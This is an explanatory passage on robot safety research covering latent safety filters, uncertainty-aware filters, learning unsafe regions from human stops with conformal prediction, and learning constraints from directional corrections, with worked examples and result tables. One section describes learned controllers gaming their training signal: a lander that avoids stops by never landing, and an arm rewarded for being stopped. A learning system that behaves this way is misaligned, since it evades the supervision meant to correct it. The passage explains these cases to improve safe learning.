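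Suppose a cup has a margin of 1 when upright, 0.5 when leaning, 0.2 when tipping over and −1 once it has spilled. From the tipping state, every action leads to a spill, so its value is −1, the smaller of 0.2 and −1, and nobody has to label that state as dangerous. From the leaning state, the arm can slow down and bring the cup upright, so the value is 0.5.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) shows the difference between a classifier trained on failures and a safety value in a simulation where an arm must lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one 28-step run, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the other blocks began to tip. The classifier reacted only at the last step, when they had fallen.

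If no action avoids failure, the method can still choose the one with the highest value, but that may not prevent any harm. A more cautious approach specifies a backup behaviour in advance, such as braking while holding the cup level. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes a filter that accepts an action only if the backup could still bring the robot to safety afterwards. A robot that starts in a state from which the backup can reach safety always has at least one permitted action, the backup itself. However, the filter also blocks actions from which a better recovery would have succeeded.

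### Learned predictors of failure

A simpler option is to train a network to predict failure from past runs. The engineer doesn't need equations of motion, but the recordings must include failures, which people label. Someone also has to set the level of predicted risk at which the robot intervenes, and conformal prediction can do this using people's stops.

Nakamura and colleagues compared their reachability filter with a predictor called SQRL on the block-lifting task. When SQRL's risk estimate is above the threshold, the robot switches to the action with the lowest predicted risk, even if that risk is still high. The results below come from 50 runs per method.

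| Method | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving SQRL's threshold prevented few additional accidents but stopped the robot from finishing most runs. The comparison includes only one threshold for the reachability filter, so it doesn't show whether that filter is less sensitive to the choice of threshold.

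SQRL's threshold is also hard to interpret because the predictor discounts later failures. If the score falls by 5% for each step of delay and the robot takes 15 steps per second, a spill that is certain to happen in three seconds scores only about 0.1. A 10% chance of an immediate spill gets the same score.

### Latent safety filters

Reachability analysis needs a model of the robot's surroundings, and nobody has good equations for a soft bag full of sweets. Nakamura and colleagues instead learned the model from camera images. Their *latent safety filter* works in five steps:

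1. The robot records camera images, its own position and its actions over many runs. For a test with an open bag of Skittles, the team collected 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled sweets.
2. A neural network compresses each image into a set of numbers called the *latent state*. Another network, the *world model*, learns to predict the next latent state from recent ones and the robot's actions.
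3. A person marks the images that show a spill, and a classifier learns to recognize spills from the latent state.
4. Reinforcement learning inside the world model estimates the safety value and trains a fallback policy that tries to keep this value high. This step causes no further spills on the real robot.
5. Fifteen times a second, the world model predicts the result of the next proposed action. If the predicted safety value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

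To test the filter, the team trained a deliberately poor policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets inside. Without the seal or the filter, the policy spilled sweets in 73.4% of runs. With the filter, it spilled them in 26.4% (four of 15 runs). Three of those spills were a single Skittle, and the other was 24% of the bag. With only 15 runs, the true spill rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 8% and 55%.

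The same filter did not hinder a good policy, which dropped one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it. It also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it did not prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image network recognized the new bags as similar, while the world model had never learned how they move.

The latent state may also leave out something important. A full cup and an empty one can look identical from a low camera. If both produce the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike, so if it blocks a fast movement with the full cup, it also blocks that movement with the empty one.

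Mootz and colleagues measure this problem by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. They define the *overlap* as the share of safe examples that fall in a cell with at least one unsafe example. If 200 of 1,000 safe examples fall in such cells, a filter that makes one decision per cell must block at least 20% of the safe examples to catch every unsafe one in the data. They compared three designs on a visual navigation task. A separate image network trained only on safety labels had the lowest overlap, and its filter blocked the fewest safe actions.

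### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

A world model can make convincing but false predictions about situations it has never encountered. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car heading into a forbidden area that was missing from the training data. The model predicted that the car would suddenly appear somewhere safe. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive on.

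Their extension, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much their predictions differ. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the filter counts the result as a failure, even if the classifier doesn't flag it. Reachability analysis then steers the robot away from both known failures and unfamiliar situations. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that familiar situations rarely exceed it. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch a given share of dangerous situations.

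The team tested UNISafe on a robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it. The training data contained 480 successful runs, 90 failures and 150 runs of random movement without contact. The researchers replayed 50 sequences of actions that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and 82% with the earlier latent filter.

A more cautious filter also leaves more tasks unfinished. In a simulated block-pulling task with 1,000 starting positions, UNISafe reduced failures to 20%, from 30% with the earlier filter. But unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%, and the filter intervened in about 38% of steps instead of 7%.

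When even the fallback action leads somewhere unfamiliar, Seo and colleagues' system halts the robot so that a person can help. Halting is reasonable for an arm beside a Jenga tower, but not for a drone in mid-air.

Disagreement between networks is an imperfect warning because they can all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch that made a simulated car go 1.5 times faster than in training. UNISafe's networks continued to agree until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the camera shows next. When the error grows, the filter widens the range of possible states and uses the lowest safety value among them.

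The method was tested on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, with 480 runs across all methods and conditions. When the world model received camera images ten steps (about 0.7 seconds) late, the method rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter. It provides no formal safety guarantee, and it can react only after a prediction has started to go wrong.

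### AnySafe

The limits described so far are fixed before the robot starts work. But a user may want to add one for the day, such as keeping coffee away from the spot on the table where a laptop is sitting. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user show the robot an image of the outcome to avoid.

The filter compares the latent state of that image with the robot's predicted state. Raw similarity works poorly because two images can look alike for reasons unrelated to safety. The team trained another network on labelled images so that similarity reflected how close the objects in them were to each other. They then used conformal prediction to set how similar a state could be before it counted as a failure. They trained the filter to avoid the states shown in images picked at random from the world model's data, so it didn't need retraining for each new request.

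In the hardware test, an arm swept small objects across a table with a brush. The researchers recorded 30 sweeps towards different forbidden places and replayed them with AnySafe's filter on. The objects were too close to the forbidden place in fewer than 2% of the recorded states. The researchers had also trained separate fixed filters on particular forbidden places. AnySafe recognized a forbidden place between two of these, but none of the fixed filters did.

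The method works only for kinds of images that were in the world model's training data. An image also doesn't show the user's reason for the limit. The sweeping filter had learned to compare positions, so given a picture of coffee beside a laptop, it would keep even a harmless empty cup away from that spot.

### Teaching how early and how strongly to intervene

Two people can agree on where an obstacle is and still want different warnings as they approach it. In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, Zhang and Tron (2026) let a drone operator teach these preferences through a handheld force-feedback stylus. A barrier filter calculates a safer command, and the stylus turns the difference between this command and the operator's into a force, but the operator's command still controls the drone.

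Because the command sets the drone's acceleration, the barrier condition includes the rate at which the approach itself changes:

$$\ddot h \ge -k_1 h - k_2 \dot h.$$

The number $k_1$ weights the remaining distance, and $k_2$ weights the approach speed. Together they determine how early the force begins and how strong it becomes. They are hard to tune by hand because small changes can affect the force in unexpected ways.

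Instead, the operator flies once with standard settings, replays the flight and strengthens or weakens the force at a few moments. A statistical method estimates the preferred force between those moments, and an optimizer adjusts $k_1$ and $k_2$ to match it. In a simulated flight, using one pair of values for all obstacles reduced the mean squared error in the force by 19.4%, and using separate pairs for the two most informative types of object reduced it by 23.1%. Zhang and Tron measured these reductions on the same 358 moments they used to fit the values, so they don't show how well the settings would match the operator's preferences on another flight.

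They also tried the method on a small real drone. The operator asked for a stronger force near one obstacle, a weaker force near another and none near a third, and the forces on a later flight followed that pattern. Turning off a warning is less risky when the operator is flying the drone. Rankings can tune similar settings in a filter that overrides the robot, but a preference for fewer interventions could then let the robot approach an obstacle so fast that its motors can't stop it in time.

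## Learning an unsafe region from human stops

When someone stops the coffee robot, the learning program receives one label for one moment. Learning an unsafe region from many such labels requires assumptions about why the person pressed the button and what would have happened if they hadn't.

### What a stop leaves unknown

The action the robot was taking when the stop arrived may have been harmless. Suppose the arm grips a cup badly at the counter, and six seconds later someone stops it because the cup is slipping. The bad grip caused the problem, but the stop marks the last few centimetres of movement as unsafe. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Saunders and colleagues point out that in Pong, a mistake can come hundreds of frames before the point it loses.

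The person's reaction time moves the mark even later. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) tested delayed stops on a simulated lunar lander, with a program in place of the human. A method that learned only to avoid stops landed successfully in 62% of runs when the stops were immediate and in 1% when they came 32 steps late. The paper's own method, RIFT, also penalizes the robot for departing from an earlier policy that could already partly do the task. It succeeded in about 99% of runs at every delay.

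Sometimes no single action is to blame. In Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), a hidden cost builds up over the run, and the chance of a stop at step $h$ is

$$\Pr(\text{stop at } h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C_h - b)}},$$

where $C_h$ is the total cost so far and $b$ represents the observer's patience. If $b$ is 5 and each jerk of the cup adds 1, the chance of a stop at each step is 12% after three jerks, 50% after five and 88% after seven. The seventh jerk is no worse than the first. To recover the hidden costs, Tennenholtz and colleagues fit them to every step, including those without a stop, because a person who sees a jerk and does nothing has also provided information.

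A stop also prevents the team from seeing whether it was needed, since the arm might have turned away from the child by itself. Nobody can replay that moment on a real robot, but in a simulator the team can record the stop and let the run continue.

Unnecessary stops can harm learning more than missed ones, because they cut off the rest of the run. In Pronovost and colleagues' lander experiments, RIFT still succeeded 95% of the time when the supervising program missed 99% of the necessary stops. Its success rate fell to 61% when false stops were frequent enough to interrupt about 99% of good runs.

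Finally, a robot can avoid stops without doing its job. When the program stopped the lander only for descending too fast near the ground, the method that learned from stops alone kept the lander in the air. A coffee robot could likewise leave the cup on the counter. This matters less if the stops define only a safety limit and something else, such as a task reward, leads the robot to deliver the coffee.

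### How ending a run distorts the reward

Engineers often subtract a point for every step so that the robot finishes quickly. An arm with 50 steps left will then lose another 50 points if it carries on, but none if someone stops it and the run ends. It may therefore learn to swing the cup at someone's face, because that gets the run stopped.

If the reward is instead 1 point for every step, the robot loses 50 points from the same stop. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, includes two tasks that expose this problem. In both, the learner can keep moving or end the run early. The first task gives +1 per step and the second gives −1, so an algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending runs does badly on the first and well on the second.

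A penalty for being stopped helps only if it exceeds what the robot gains by being stopped. With 50 steps left, the robot is still 20 points better off being stopped if the penalty is 30 points. A 60-point penalty would be enough then, but not with 200 steps left.

A better remedy is to change how the learner treats the end of the run. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a common software interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes termination from truncation. A run terminates when no more reward is available, as when the task has succeeded or failed. It is truncated when something cuts it short even though it could have continued. After a truncation, the learner adds its own estimate of the reward the rest of the run would have earned.

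Pronovost and colleagues treat a stop as a truncation. The learner's target for the step is

$$-e + \gamma V(s'),$$

where $e$ is 1 if the person stopped the robot and 0 otherwise, $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. In the coffee example, ignoring the discount, a stop with a 10-point penalty now scores −60 and carrying on scores −50. The stop costs exactly the 10 points that the engineer intended.

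To show how strong the distortion can be, the team removed the penalty for stops but kept treating each stop as a termination. The lander still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. Truncation also has a weakness, because the estimate $V(s')$ has to come from runs that continued through similar states. If people always stop the robot in those states, there are no such runs and the estimate is a guess.

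### The 2018 car experiment

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used a safety driver's interventions to train a real car to follow a lane. They fitted a two-seat electric Renault with a forward-facing camera and trained it on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The reward was the car's forward speed, and a run ended when the driver intervened, so the value of a state was the expected distance the car would travel before the next intervention. Because the reward was positive, ending a run early reduced the car's total reward, which helped training by discouraging driving that led to interventions.

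After each intervention, the driver steered the car back to the centre of the lane. The learner used only the fact that the run had ended and didn't copy the driver's steering. After 11 training runs and 15 minutes, the car drove the whole route without an intervention. A car that drove straight at constant speed needed one about every 23 metres.

The safety driver sometimes intervened for reasons unrelated to the car's driving, such as another driver wanting to use the road. In these cases, the safety driver could choose an "undo" command, which deleted the run and restored the policy the car had before that run. Without such a command, the car would learn that an ordinary stretch of road was dangerous.

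Kendall and colleagues also noticed that the training signal weakens as interventions become rarer. In their simulator, ending runs more cautiously produced a better policy. On the real road, the driver took over once the car had left the lane and could no longer recover.

Two years later, *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) applied the idea to a small wheeled robot on public pavements. A person followed the robot with a remote control and intervened when it hit something or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. The data covered 17.4 kilometres and 1,926 interventions, or about one every nine metres. A neural network took a camera image and a planned sequence of steering commands and predicted the chance of an intervention at each step. The robot followed the plan with the lowest sum of these chances. Because the predictions take the whole sequence into account, an intervention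 doesn't have to be attributed to the last action before it. *LaND* outperformed a standard imitation method and the method used on the 2018 car.

### Modelling when people press the button

A cautious supervisor may press the button two seconds before a collision, while another waits until the last moment. If the learner treats their stops alike, it will put the danger in the wrong place for at least one of them. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a formula for the chance that a person stops the robot in state $s$:

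$$P(\text{stop} \mid s, \pi) = 1 - \exp\Big(-\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big]\Big).$$

The sum is the danger the person expects if the robot keeps following its policy $\pi$, where $c$ is the danger at each step. $\gamma$ describes how much the person cares about danger further ahead, and $\alpha$ describes how readily they press the button.

Suppose a single hazard has a cost of 1 and $\alpha$ is 1. When the robot reaches the hazard, the chance of a stop is 63%. Ten steps earlier, the chance is 10% if the person's $\gamma$ is 0.8 and 56% if it is 0.98. A learner that assumes 0.98 when the true value is 0.8 will tend to place the hazard too far beyond the point where the person stopped the robot.

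The formula also depends on what the person thinks the robot will do next. Someone who expects the arm to brake may let it approach quickly, while someone who has just watched it fail may stop it in the same state.

Poletti and colleagues used stops and uninterrupted runs to estimate the costs in a simulated world with five hazards. After 100 rounds of feedback, their robot earned about five times as much reward as the best robot trained without stops. But the supervisor was a program that followed the same formula, which is the easiest possible case for the learner.

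They then showed 100 volunteers nine videos of a simulated robot and asked whether and when they would stop it. In three of the four videos where stopping times were compared, the typical human time was close to the model's for at least one of four values of $\gamma$. This test is lenient because any of the four values could count as a match. The volunteers also reported a time in a video, which is easier than pressing a button before a moving robot hits something.

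### Turning stops into a region

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, don't model the person at all. They assume only that future failures will resemble the ones the person has already stopped. Their method works in four steps:

1. A person watches runs of a fixed policy, usually in simulation, and stops each one when it becomes unsafe. The last state of each stopped run is an *error state*.
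2. The program gives any new state a score, which in the simplest version is its distance from the nearest error state. A low score means that the state looks dangerous.
3. To set a threshold, the program computes the same score for each error state, using only the other error states. It sorts these $N$ scores and takes the one in position $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, where $\epsilon$ is the chosen miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
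4. While the robot runs, the program gives a warning whenever the current score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the coffee arm slides a cup along a straight track and a person has stopped it nine times, at 10, 11, 13, 16, 20, 27, 29, 34 and 46 centimetres. The distances from each stop to its nearest neighbour, in order of size, are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 12 centimetres. For a miss rate of 20%, $k$ is 8, so the threshold is 5 centimetres. The unsafe region is every position within 5 centimetres of a stop, so it covers 5 to 39 centimetres and 41 to 51 centimetres.

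This works because the next error state is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, provided it comes from the same source as the first nine. Conformal prediction relies on this argument and needs no assumption about the shape of the dangerous area.

The same argument explains why the miss rate has a floor. For a miss rate of 10%, $k$ is 9, the threshold grows to 12 centimetres, and the region becomes a single stretch of 60 centimetres. For 5%, $k$ would be 10, but there are only nine distances. Nothing in the data shows how far away a tenth stop might be if it turned out to be the most isolated of all, and the chance of that is one in ten. In general, the smallest miss rate the method can enforce is

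$$\epsilon_{\min} = \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

For 25 stops, that is 1/26, or about 3.8%. A miss rate of 1% needs 99 stops. Methods that set aside some stops to choose the threshold have a higher minimum miss rate. Feldman and colleagues reserved ten of the 25 stops for this when they compared standard classifiers with their method, so the classifiers' minimum was 1/11, or about 9.1%.

If a share $\beta$ of all runs become unsafe, at most a share $\epsilon\beta$ do so without warning. Estimating $\beta$ as $N$ stops in $P$ runs and using the smallest possible $\epsilon$ gives

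$$\frac{N}{P} \times \frac{1}{N+1} \approx \frac{1}{P}.$$

So after watching 100 runs, a team can't use this bound to claim that fewer than about 1% of future runs will fail without warning, no matter how many of the 100 it stopped. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of stops, so with an unlucky set, the rate of failures without warning can be higher than the bound.

A warning that never turns off has a low miss rate, so false alarms matter too. To reduce them, the full method also uses states from safe runs. Its score is the squared distance to the nearest error state minus the squared distance to the nearest safe state, and lower scores are more suspicious. A position 3 centimetres from the nearest error state and 1 centimetre from the nearest safe state scores 8. If the nearest safe state is 10 centimetres away instead, the score is −91, which is far more suspicious. In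 simulated drone flights, this version gave fewer false alarms than using either kind of state alone. Of the standard classifiers, only a random forest did about as well.

The method can also work from camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss it. The program compressed each image to 400 numbers before measuring distances. All the compression methods kept the average miss rate below the chosen limit, but simple statistical ones produced fewer false alarms than CLIP, a large image network trained on other data.

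### A warning can arrive too late to brake

Under Feldman and colleagues' theorem, a warning counts as successful even if it first appears at the error state. The proof uses only that state. If a run ends without any warning, there was none at its final state, and the threshold limits this to a share of at most $\epsilon$ of failures. Earlier warnings may well occur, but the theorem doesn't establish how often. If the person marked the moment when coffee landed on someone's hand, a warning at that moment would satisfy the guarantee but come too late to protect that hand.

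The remedy is for a person to mark an earlier state, either by stopping the robot during the run when harm looks likely or by going back through the recording and marking the state several steps before the harm. The theorem then applies to the earlier state. If every mark is eight steps before the harm, at least $1-\epsilon$ of failing runs will trigger a warning eight or more steps before the harm.

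How far back to go depends on the stopping distance. An arm moving at 1 m/s with an automatic delay of 0.1 seconds and gentle braking at 1.7 m/s² needs 39 centimetres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 0.39 seconds, which is eight steps for a controller that runs 20 times a second. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 2 m/s the arm would need about 1.4 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 14 steps without braking.

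Earlier states are harder to tell apart from harmless ones. Suppose ten of 100 runs end in a spill, and in all ten the arm was approaching a hand quickly eight steps before the spill. If the arm makes the same fast approach in 30 of the other 90 runs but slows down in time, an early warning that catches all ten spills also interrupts those 30 runs, so three-quarters of the warnings are false. Marking only the spill itself would avoid most of these false warnings but leave no time to act.

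*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) found a similar trade-off with a limit that an engineer wrote. A simulated arm had to reach past two pillars that its policy couldn't observe. A penalty that began 8 centimetres from each pillar increased the arm's smallest clearance from 9.6 to 47.9 millimetres, but made its path about 19% longer. Multiplying the collision penalty by 25 to 50 produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs, because that penalty is the same whether the arm misses a pillar by a millimetre or a metre.

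People will also disagree about how early to stop the robot. When two people label the runs, Feldman and colleagues suggest building a region from each person's stops and checking what share of the other person's stops it covers. If both regions cover the expected share, the team can pool the stops. If not, the robot can keep both regions and give a warning in either. This respects both people's limits but causes more false alarms.

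### Why forbidding the region moves the errors

The obvious way to use a learned region is to forbid the robot to enter it. Feldman and colleagues tried this with a simulated drone that used MPC to cross a room containing obstacles unknown to its planner. The original controller collided in 52% of flights. They used 25 collisions to build a region with a miss rate of 10%, and tested four ways of using the data in 50 flights each.

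| Controller | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 52% |
| Switches to a backup after a warning | 14% |
| Treats the region as forbidden | 32% |
| Pays a smaller penalty for entering the region | 30% |
| Switches to recovery when a learned predictor sees high risk | 50% |

Forbidding the region changes where the drone flies. The 25 error states show where the original controller hit the obstacles, mostly on the sides it flew towards. A drone that has to avoid those places curves around them and clips a corner that the original controller rarely reached. None of the 25 collisions happened there, so the region doesn't cover it. If the drone obeys the rule perfectly, every remaining collision must happen outside the region. The 10% miss rate described the original controller's errors and doesn't apply to the new ones.

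The backup method avoids this problem for as long as possible by letting the original controller keep flying, so the drone visits the same kinds of states as in the flights used to build the region. At each step, the program checks the controller's plan for the next 20 steps. If any planned state is inside the region, a second controller takes over and steers towards the nearest recorded flight that never entered the region. It returns control once the drone is close to that flight and the predicted danger has passed, or after a time limit.

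The backup must also avoid the region, but it has a known safe path to follow. No theorem covers what happens after the switch. If the backup always succeeded, the collision rate would be at most about $0.1 \times 0.52$, or 5.2%. In these 50 flights, the actual rate was 14%. In a larger test that repeated the whole procedure 20 times for each of ten miss rates, the collision rate came close to the predicted figure. The other methods improved little or not at all as the chosen miss rate fell.

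The learned predictor did worst, even though it predicted low risk. Feldman and colleagues suspect that its recovery actions led to situations unlike its training data, where its estimates were wrong. They note that its designers had trained it on several hundred failures and then let it improve through further practice.

### From 100 simulated flights to 30 real ones

For the hardware test, the team built a realistic simulator from images of a room with a table, a lamp, a ladder and a gate. The drone's controller already had some obstacle avoidance. Without it, the drone almost always crashed, which would have left the backup with no safe flights to follow.

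One of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52 because the drone passed too low over the table, tried to go under it, flew through the ladder, or came too close to the gate. The researcher often stopped the flight before a collision, so the learned unsafe region bulged out in front of the obstacles.

The team wanted about 5% of flights to fail after the change. Since 52% of the original flights had failed, they chose a miss rate of

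$$\epsilon = \frac{0.05}{0.52} \approx 0.096.$$

This is well above the floor of 1/53, or 1.9%, and puts the threshold at the 48th of the 52 sorted scores. The 5% is a heuristic because it assumes the backup succeeds after every warning and that the real drone behaves like the simulated one.

The real drone then made 30 flights, five on each of six routes, with motion-capture cameras tracking its position. It flew higher over the table and went around the ladder. In simulation, the modified controller had kept the drone out of the suspected region on all six routes. The real drone mostly stayed out too, but occasionally crossed the threshold. In one flight, it headed for the middle of the ladder before moving to the right. Feldman and colleagues suggest that such violations may have come from differences between the simulator and the real drone, including errors in flight control and position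 estimates.

Thirty flights are too few to confirm the 5% figure. Even if none had failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 9.5%, and flying six routes five times each gives less information than flying 30 different routes. The threshold crossings also give reason to doubt that the real drone's errors follow the same pattern as the 52 simulated errors, and the guarantee on the miss rate weakens as the two patterns diverge.

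## Learning a limit from directional corrections

Unlike a stop, a push on the coffee arm shows the robot which way to change its motion. The force of the push is a less reliable guide, because a startled person shoves harder than a calm one and the same shove moves a stiff arm less than a loose one.

### Why direction is more reliable than size

Suppose the arm passes 10 centimetres too close to someone's hand, and the robot treats the size of a push as the distance it should move. If being too far away is as bad as being too close, any push of less than 20 centimetres away from the hand improves the path. When the arm is only 1 centimetre too close, a push of more than 2 centimetres makes the path worse, even though its direction is still right.

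In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) compared robots that learned only from the direction of a correction with robots that also used its size. Seventeen volunteers used a keyboard to teach a simulated arm to avoid an obstacle and a simulated drone to fly through a gate. With direction alone, they succeeded in 97.65% of rounds with the arm and 94% with the drone. When the robot also used size, they succeeded in 80% and 82%. A successful round took three or four corrections with direction alone, and 11 or 12 with size. The length of the key press represented the size of a push, so the study doesn't show how well a robot could read the force of a real one.

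### Rewards learned from pushes

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) treats a person's push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. Robots have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance, giving way and then returning to their original path. In the paper, the robot's reward is a sum of *features*, such as the cup's tilt or its height above the table, each multiplied by a weight. A push changes the weights, so the arm behaves differently for the rest of the task. People who tried this on a real seven-joint arm preferred it to a robot that didn't learn.

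However, someone who presses the cup down towards the table may also tilt it slightly by accident, and the robot could infer that they want it tilted. Losey and colleagues therefore have the robot update only the feature that the person most likely meant to correct. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) interprets several pushes together instead of one at a time.

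All of these methods learn a reward or a cost, which the robot can trade against other goals. If passing close to a hand has a cost of 10 and a detour has a cost of 8, the arm takes the detour. If someone later makes fast delivery more valuable, raising the detour's cost to 12, the arm passes close to the hand, which a safety limit would still forbid.

### How safe MPC alignment works

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use corrections to learn a limit inside a planner. They call it the first method to learn safety constraints from human feedback, although Poletti and colleagues had used stops for this a year earlier. The limit has the same weighted form as Losey and colleagues' reward:

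$$g_\theta(\xi) = \phi_0(\xi) + \theta_1\phi_1(\xi) + \dots + \theta_r\phi_r(\xi) \le 0.$$

Here $\xi$ is the robot's plan for the next few moments, the functions $\phi_1$ to $\phi_r$ are features an engineer chose, and $\theta_1$ to $\theta_r$ are the weights the robot must learn. The first feature, $\phi_0$, has a fixed weight of 1, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number would not change the limit.

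The planner minimizes

$$B(\xi,\theta) = J(\xi) - \gamma\ln(-g_\theta(\xi)),$$

where $J$ is the cost of the task and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the *logarithmic barrier*. With $\gamma = 1$, the barrier adds 0.7 to the cost when the margin $-g_\theta$ is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. At the limit itself the cost is infinite, so no task reward can outweigh it. A larger $\gamma$ keeps the robot further from the limit.

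The robot starts with a range for each weight. Together, these ranges form a box that should contain the weights matching the person's limit. The robot plans with the weights at the centre of the box. When the person corrects the plan $\xi_i$ in direction $a_i$, the robot keeps only the weights that satisfy two conditions:

$$\theta^\top h_i \le b_i \quad\text{and}\quad \theta^\top\phi(\xi_i) < -\phi_0(\xi_i),$$

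with

$$h_i = -\langle a_i,\nabla J(\xi_i)\rangle\,\phi(\xi_i) + \gamma\,\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial u}(\xi_i)\,a_i,$$

$$b_i = \langle a_i,\nabla J(\xi_i)\rangle\,\phi_0(\xi_i) - \gamma\,\langle a_i,\nabla\phi_0(\xi_i)\rangle.$$

The gradients measure how the task cost and the features change when the planned actions $u$ change. The left-hand inequality, the *direction condition*, keeps the weights under which the correction lowers $B$ or leaves it unchanged. Doubling $a_i$ doubles both $h_i$ and $b_i$ and leaves the inequality unchanged, so the size of the push doesn't matter. The right-hand inequality, the *timing condition*, keeps the weights under which the current plan is still safe, because Xie and colleagues assume that people correct a robot before it breaks their limit.

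The current plan is the best one under the current weights, so the boundary of the direction condition always passes through those weights. If they were near the edge of the remaining space, a correction might remove only a small part of it. The robot therefore chooses its next weights at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside that space.

### Five pushes to find one distance

The coffee arm could use this method to learn a single number, the distance $\theta$ it must keep from a person's hand. If $d$ is the planned distance, the limit is $\theta - d \le 0$. Suppose the starting range for $\theta$ is 0 to 32 centimetres and the person's actual limit is 21.5 centimetres. With the direction condition alone, a push away from the hand rules out every value below the current estimate, and a push towards the hand rules out every value above it.

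| Correction | Estimate | Push | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 cm | Away | 16–32 cm |
| 2 | 24 cm | Closer | 16–24 cm |
| 3 | 20 cm | Away | 20–24 cm |
| 4 | 22 cm | Closer | 20–22 cm |
| 5 | 21 cm | Away | 21–22 cm |

Each push halves the range, so five pushes shrink it to 1/32 of its original width. But three of the five estimates were too low, so a real arm could come closer to the hand than it should while it learns. Starting at 32 centimetres and moving in 1 centimetre per push would never make the estimate more than 1 centimetre too low, but would take about ten pushes.

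### The bound on the number of corrections

With two or more weights, the guarantee is weaker than halving. Each correction leaves at most a fraction $1 - 1/r$ of the volume, which is a half for two weights but 95% for 20. If the starting box $\Theta_0$ contains the weights the person would accept, the robot finds acceptable ones within

$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(\tau_r\,\rho_H^r / \mathrm{Vol}(\Theta_0)\big)}{\ln(1 - 1/r)} \right\rceil$$

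corrections. Here $\rho_H$ is the radius of a ball of acceptable weights, and $\tau_r$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $r$ dimensions.

Xie and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum with two unknown weights, each in a range 8 units wide, and an acceptable radius of 0.02. The formula gives 15.6, which rounds up to 16 corrections. The paper prints 17.28 because its calculation leaves out a factor of π. Over 50 runs with simulated corrections, the method needed 11.8 corrections on average. Another method, which treated the size and direction of each correction as the exact change required, needed 240.

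The bound grows quickly with the number of features, and both games that Xie and colleagues gave to human players used 20. In the drone game, each weight had a range of 180, so even with a generous acceptable radius of 10, the bound is about 1,200 corrections. Players could make at most 25, which in the worst case leaves 28% of the original volume. Shortening each side of the box by only 6% would have the same effect. So the theorem doesn't explain why people succeeded in the games. They probably succeeded because many different sets of weights produce an acceptable path.

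### Two games and a watering pot

Fifteen people from Arizona State University played both games. In one, they used a keyboard to guide a drone through a gate whose size and height the robot hadn't been given. In the other, they taught an arm to pass its gripper through a narrow slot. The same people then taught a real Franka arm to pour water from a watering pot into a sink while moving past it.

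| Task | Trials | Success rate | Corrections per successful trial | Maximum allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone game | 150 | 89.3% | 15.7 | 25 |
| Arm game | 150 | 89.3% | 16.5 | 25 |
| Real pouring | 75 | 84.0% | 6.9 | 15 |

The correction counts leave out failed trials, so they understate the average effort. In the games, each update took about 0.15 seconds, and the simulation paused during the update. On the real arm, the planner kept running with the old limit during updates.

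Participants corrected the real arm by moving it by hand. The arm stopped resisting as soon as they took hold of it, and the robot used the gripper's change of position as the correction. The researchers sealed the pot's nozzle during teaching to prevent spills, so participants had to imagine where the water would go. Once participants were satisfied, the researchers unsealed the nozzle. A trial succeeded if more than 50 grams of water landed in the sink, even if some also spilled onto the floor.

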